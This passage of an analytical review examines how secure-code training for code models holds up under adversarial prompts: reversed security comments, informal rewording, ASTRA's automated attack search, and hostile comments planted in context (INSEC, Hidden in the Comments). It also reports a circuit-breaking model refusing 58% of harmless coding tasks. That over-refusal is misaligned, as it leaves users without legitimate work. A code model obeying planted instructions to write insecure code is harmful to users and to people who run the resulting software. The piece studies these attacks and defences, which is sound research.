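The audit takes this as evidence that the methods learn surface patterns rather than the principles of security. The result supports that conclusion for SVEN's prefixes, but it is weaker evidence about HexaCoder and ProSec, which train the model itself. SafeCoder also trains the model itself, and its score fell less than SVEN's, although the two methods ran on different models.

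### Did working, secure code collapse?

The second part of the audit applied reversed comments and informal rewording to CodeSecEval's tasks. According to the abstract, the share of programs that are both secure and functional will "collapse to 3 to 17%" under adversarial conditions. The table gives the results as shares of the 670 programs that each model should have written:

| | No program written | Passed CodeQL | Passed unit tests | "Consensus" of all checks |
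|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, normal prompts | 20.6% | 66.3% | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| SVEN, reversed comments | 37.0% | 61.0% | 1.3% | 9.3% |
| SVEN, informal rewording | 44.5% | 49.6% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| SafeCoder, normal prompts | 26.6% | 64.8% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| SafeCoder, reversed comments | 22.2% | 71.8% | 2.8% | 9.4% |
| SafeCoder, informal rewording | 54.3% | 37.3% | 1.3% | 4.3% |

The abstract's figures are the consensus rates, which reversed comments barely changed. SVEN's rate rose from 7.0% to 9.3%, and SafeCoder's fell from 10.2% to 9.4%. Across all three methods, including PromSec, the rates ranged from 7.0% to 15.5% with normal prompts and from 3.4% to 17.6% under attack. They are low mainly because the models already did badly on CodeSecEval with normal prompts, so "collapse" is the wrong word for the effect of the attacks.

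The consensus rates are also as unreliable as for normal prompts. Under both attacks, SVEN's and SafeCoder's rates equal the share of programs that GPT-4o classified as secure, so they are best read as GPT-4o's assessment of the code.

Informal rewording roughly halved the consensus rates, but much of that drop comes from missing programs. SafeCoder produced no program in more than half of its attempts, and the audit counts each of these as a failure. Among the programs it did produce, the consensus rate fell by about a third, from 13.9% to 9.4%. The share that passed CodeQL fell only from 88% to 82%, and for SVEN that share rose from about 84% to 89%.

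An empty answer fails a user who wanted code, but it is also a poor result for an attacker, because the user notices at once and no flaw enters the software. According to the audit, the models may be refusing prompts written in an unfamiliar style. The empty answers may also occur because a model trained to continue code generates little after a comment that ends in a question.

SVEN's unit-test rate under reversed comments is the strongest evidence for the word "collapse". It fell from 5.8% to 1.3%, or from 39 programs to nine. With ten attempts at each task, the 39 successes could come from as few as four tasks, and losing three of those could explain nearly the whole drop. SafeCoder's count fell only from 20 to 19.

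The attacks may also have removed information that the models needed. According to the audit, the tasks stayed fixed, but its published example shows otherwise. The original task describes a function that reads a login token from a header called `AuthToken`. Both altered versions replace this description without naming the header. SafeCoder's program for one version and SVEN's program for the other looked for the wrong header and crashed, which can hardly be blamed on security training.

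The models would probably have failed this task anyway, because it mentions `pickle` while its hidden tests use JSON, as with `getPickleData`. But if other altered prompts lost details in the same way, part of the decline in unit-test results is due to missing specifications, and the audit's figures cannot separate that part from a loss of security.

PromSec's results show how misleading an analyser's scores can be under attack. In PromSec's own test, Bandit rated 88% of the programs secure with normal prompts and between 90% and 98% under every attack. On CodeSecEval, more than 99% of PromSec's programs passed CodeQL under both reversed comments and informal rewording, but the share that passed the unit tests fell from 13.3% to 3.1% with reversed comments and 4.8% with informal rewording.

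### What ASTRA measured for ProSec

There seems to be no published test of HexaCoder under adversarial prompts. For ProSec, the closest work is *ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with it, including Xiangzhe Xu, who led both projects. *ASTRA* describes a system that automatically searches for realistic requests, and for weak points in a model's reasoning, that lead to unsafe answers.

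*ASTRA* reports that more than half of its attacks on secure coding succeeded overall in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, where its team competed as attackers. The defending systems came from five teams that had trained their models for safety, including the teams behind *PurpCode*, AlquistCoder and Hokie Tokie. The defenders are anonymous in the results, so the success rates cannot be matched to a method, but they show that an extensive search can still find many weak points after security training.

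*ASTRA* also gives figures for ProSec and SafeCoder, but they come from the ordinary PurpleLlama test and involve no attack:

| | Vulnerable code ratio | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| ProSec | 33.47% | 34.15% |
| SafeCoder, own loss | 42.88% | 19.75% |
| SafeCoder's data, preference loss | 44.72% | 28.93% |

Two of these vulnerable code ratios, 33.47% and 44.72%, are identical to those in the ProSec paper for Phi3-mini, so they are probably the same measurements and not independent confirmation. The new result, in the middle row, is that SafeCoder with its own loss did slightly better on security than the version in ProSec's main comparison, but had much lower utility. Measured against SafeCoder with its own loss, ProSec's relative reduction in flagged code would be 22% instead of 25%.

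In a further comparison, Llama-3.1-8B was more secure when trained with circuit breaking than with ProSec. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's output when the model detects an unsafe request. This comparison also seems to have used ordinary tasks, because *ASTRA* mentions its own attack prompts only in later experiments.

Circuit breaking scored high, but it also made the model refuse 58% of harmless coding tasks in a separate test. The team examined the model's internals and concluded that it had learned to recognise tasks that might lead to a flaw rather than to write secure code. ProSec avoids this problem because its training pairs contain no refusals.

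### Training on discovered failures

The most informative evidence on how ProSec's approach holds up under attack comes from an experiment with similar data. The ASTRA team trained a model with deliberative alignment, in which the model reasons through a set of safety rules before it answers, then tested it on attack prompts that the original model had always failed. The trained model resisted 50% to 60% of them, and did better when the team added varied coding tasks made with a procedure like ProSec's.

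The 50% to 60% figure overstates what the training achieved. The team chose prompts for which the original model had written insecure code, so its score was zero. Some of those failures were presumably due to chance, and almost any change to the model would have turned a few into successes. The comparison with and without the extra tasks avoids this problem because both models were tested on the same prompts. It suggests that ProSec-style tasks can make a model harder to attack, at least when combined with explicit reasoning about security.

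*ASTRA* also reports that the failures it discovers lead to "17% more effective alignment training", which would support the Hokie Tokie team's approach of training on repaired failures. However, this figure appears only in the abstract, and no experiment clearly corresponds to it. The paper is good evidence that such training helps somewhat, but the 17% figure is weak evidence of how much.

ASTRA also found that attacks succeeded more often when the code had a complicated structure, such as data passing through global variables. The success rate rose from 14% for simple programs to 41% for the hardest against a defence that screened requests with a separate model, but only from 16% to 20% against deliberative alignment. ProSec and HexaCoder train on short programs, so they probably prepare a model poorly for complicated ones.

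The kind of program mattered even more. When ASTRA stopped varying it, the success rate fell from 100% to 91% against CodeLlama-7B and from 99% to 84% against Phi-4-mini. ASTRA suggests that a model may guard against command injection in a web server but overlook the same flaw in a command-line tool. ProSec's utility pairs could reinforce this habit, because a command-line program doesn't need sanitising against cross-site scripting but could need it against other weaknesses.

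### When the user asks for the flaw

If a user tells a model to disable input validation and it does, the audit counts the result as a security failure, though one could equally say that the model followed its instructions.

People can have good reasons to ask for insecure code. A teacher may need a vulnerable web page for a lesson, and the developer of a static analyser needs flawed programs to test it on. Many methods in this field also depend on such requests, because they use language models to write the flawed programs in their training data.

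Overriding the user can also break software, as when models removed a required network setting to satisfy a Semgrep rule.

On the other hand, the person who gives the instruction often does not bear the consequences. Visitors to the greeting page never agreed to have their browsers run an attacker's script. The user may also not understand what the instruction does, or may have forgotten that a comment from an early prototype is still in the file.

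The audit instead assumes an attacker who can only send requests to the model. It concedes that the insecure code she receives may not harm her, but argues that the damage is to the provider's reputation and to software that others later use. This argument is not very persuasive when the attacker is the user, because anyone who knows enough to request code without a check can delete the check by hand.

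On balance, secure-code training can succeed even if the model obeys a user's clear request to skip a check, though a good answer would mention the risk. The training would fail if that permission made the model careless about everything else. The audit's overall percentages do not distinguish between these two cases.

With reversed comments, which instruct the model to leave protections out, 80.6% of SafeCoder's programs still counted as secure, so the model apparently did not follow most of these instructions. A security engineer might call that robust, but a user who wanted the protections left out would call it a failure to follow instructions.

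### Instructions planted by someone else

A model has no reason to obey an instruction to write insecure code when it comes from someone other than the user. Coding assistants read open files, imported modules and pasted snippets along with the user's request, and any of these can contain a comment instructing the model to write insecure code. The user may never see that comment.

In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) tested ten open-weight code models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. When the context contained an insecure instruction, 77.4% to 92.3% of completions had a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary tasks without such instructions. The two sets of tasks were different, which may explain part of the gap, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from the choice of tasks alone.

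Instruction tuning made almost no difference, with averages of 86.5% for base models and 84.5% for instruction-tuned ones. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Munir and colleagues did not test models with heavy safety training. They interpret the result as a sign that models readily follow instructions, no matter who wrote them.

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler et al., 2025) introduced INSEC, an attack that adds a short comment to the model's input. It raised the share of vulnerable code by up to 60 percentage points on engines that included GitHub Copilot. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev, who developed SVEN, also worked on INSEC, but none of the engines they attacked had been through security training like SVEN's.

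These numbers are much worse than the 8- and 13-point drops in the audit. SafeCoder's and SVEN's training may have made the models more resistant, or the audit's comments may have been less effective. The studies used different tasks, models and ways of detecting flaws, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right. Resistance to planted instructions could be a large part of the practical value of secure-code training, but nobody seems to have measured it for HexaCoder or ProSec.

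Simple defences help only a little. When Jenko and colleagues added a comment saying that the code should be secure, the share of vulnerable programs from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct under attack fell from 76% to 62%, compared with 22% without the attack. Stripping all comments from the input would remove the planted instruction, but it also cut the rate of working code on ordinary tasks by about 10%. Checking the finished code catches more vulnerable programs, but the best single detector that Munir and colleagues tried still missed about a third of them, and conventional static analysers missed more.

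HexaCoder's two-step generation might give some unintended protection, because a hostile comment further down the file cannot influence which libraries the model imports in the first step. But the model reads the comment in the second step, and it might not use a safe library even if one is available.

The underlying problem is that the model receives the user's text and text from untrusted sources as a single input. A reversed security comment looks the same whether the user or an attacker wrote it, so knowing more about secure coding does not help the model decide whether to obey it. Munir and colleagues therefore recommend defences that track where each piece of text came from. Some existing methods mark untrusted text in the prompt, and others train the model to prioritise trusted instructions. SecAlign, one of the latter, uses preference optimisation, as ProSec does.

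ProSec's data format would suit this kind of training. The prompt for a new pair could combine an ordinary task with a hostile comment marked as third-party text. The preferred program would ignore the comment, and the rejected one would obey it. Without the mark, the model could learn to ignore the user's own comments as well. In a matching utility pair, the user's part of the prompt could contain a legitimate instruction, and the preferred program would follow it.
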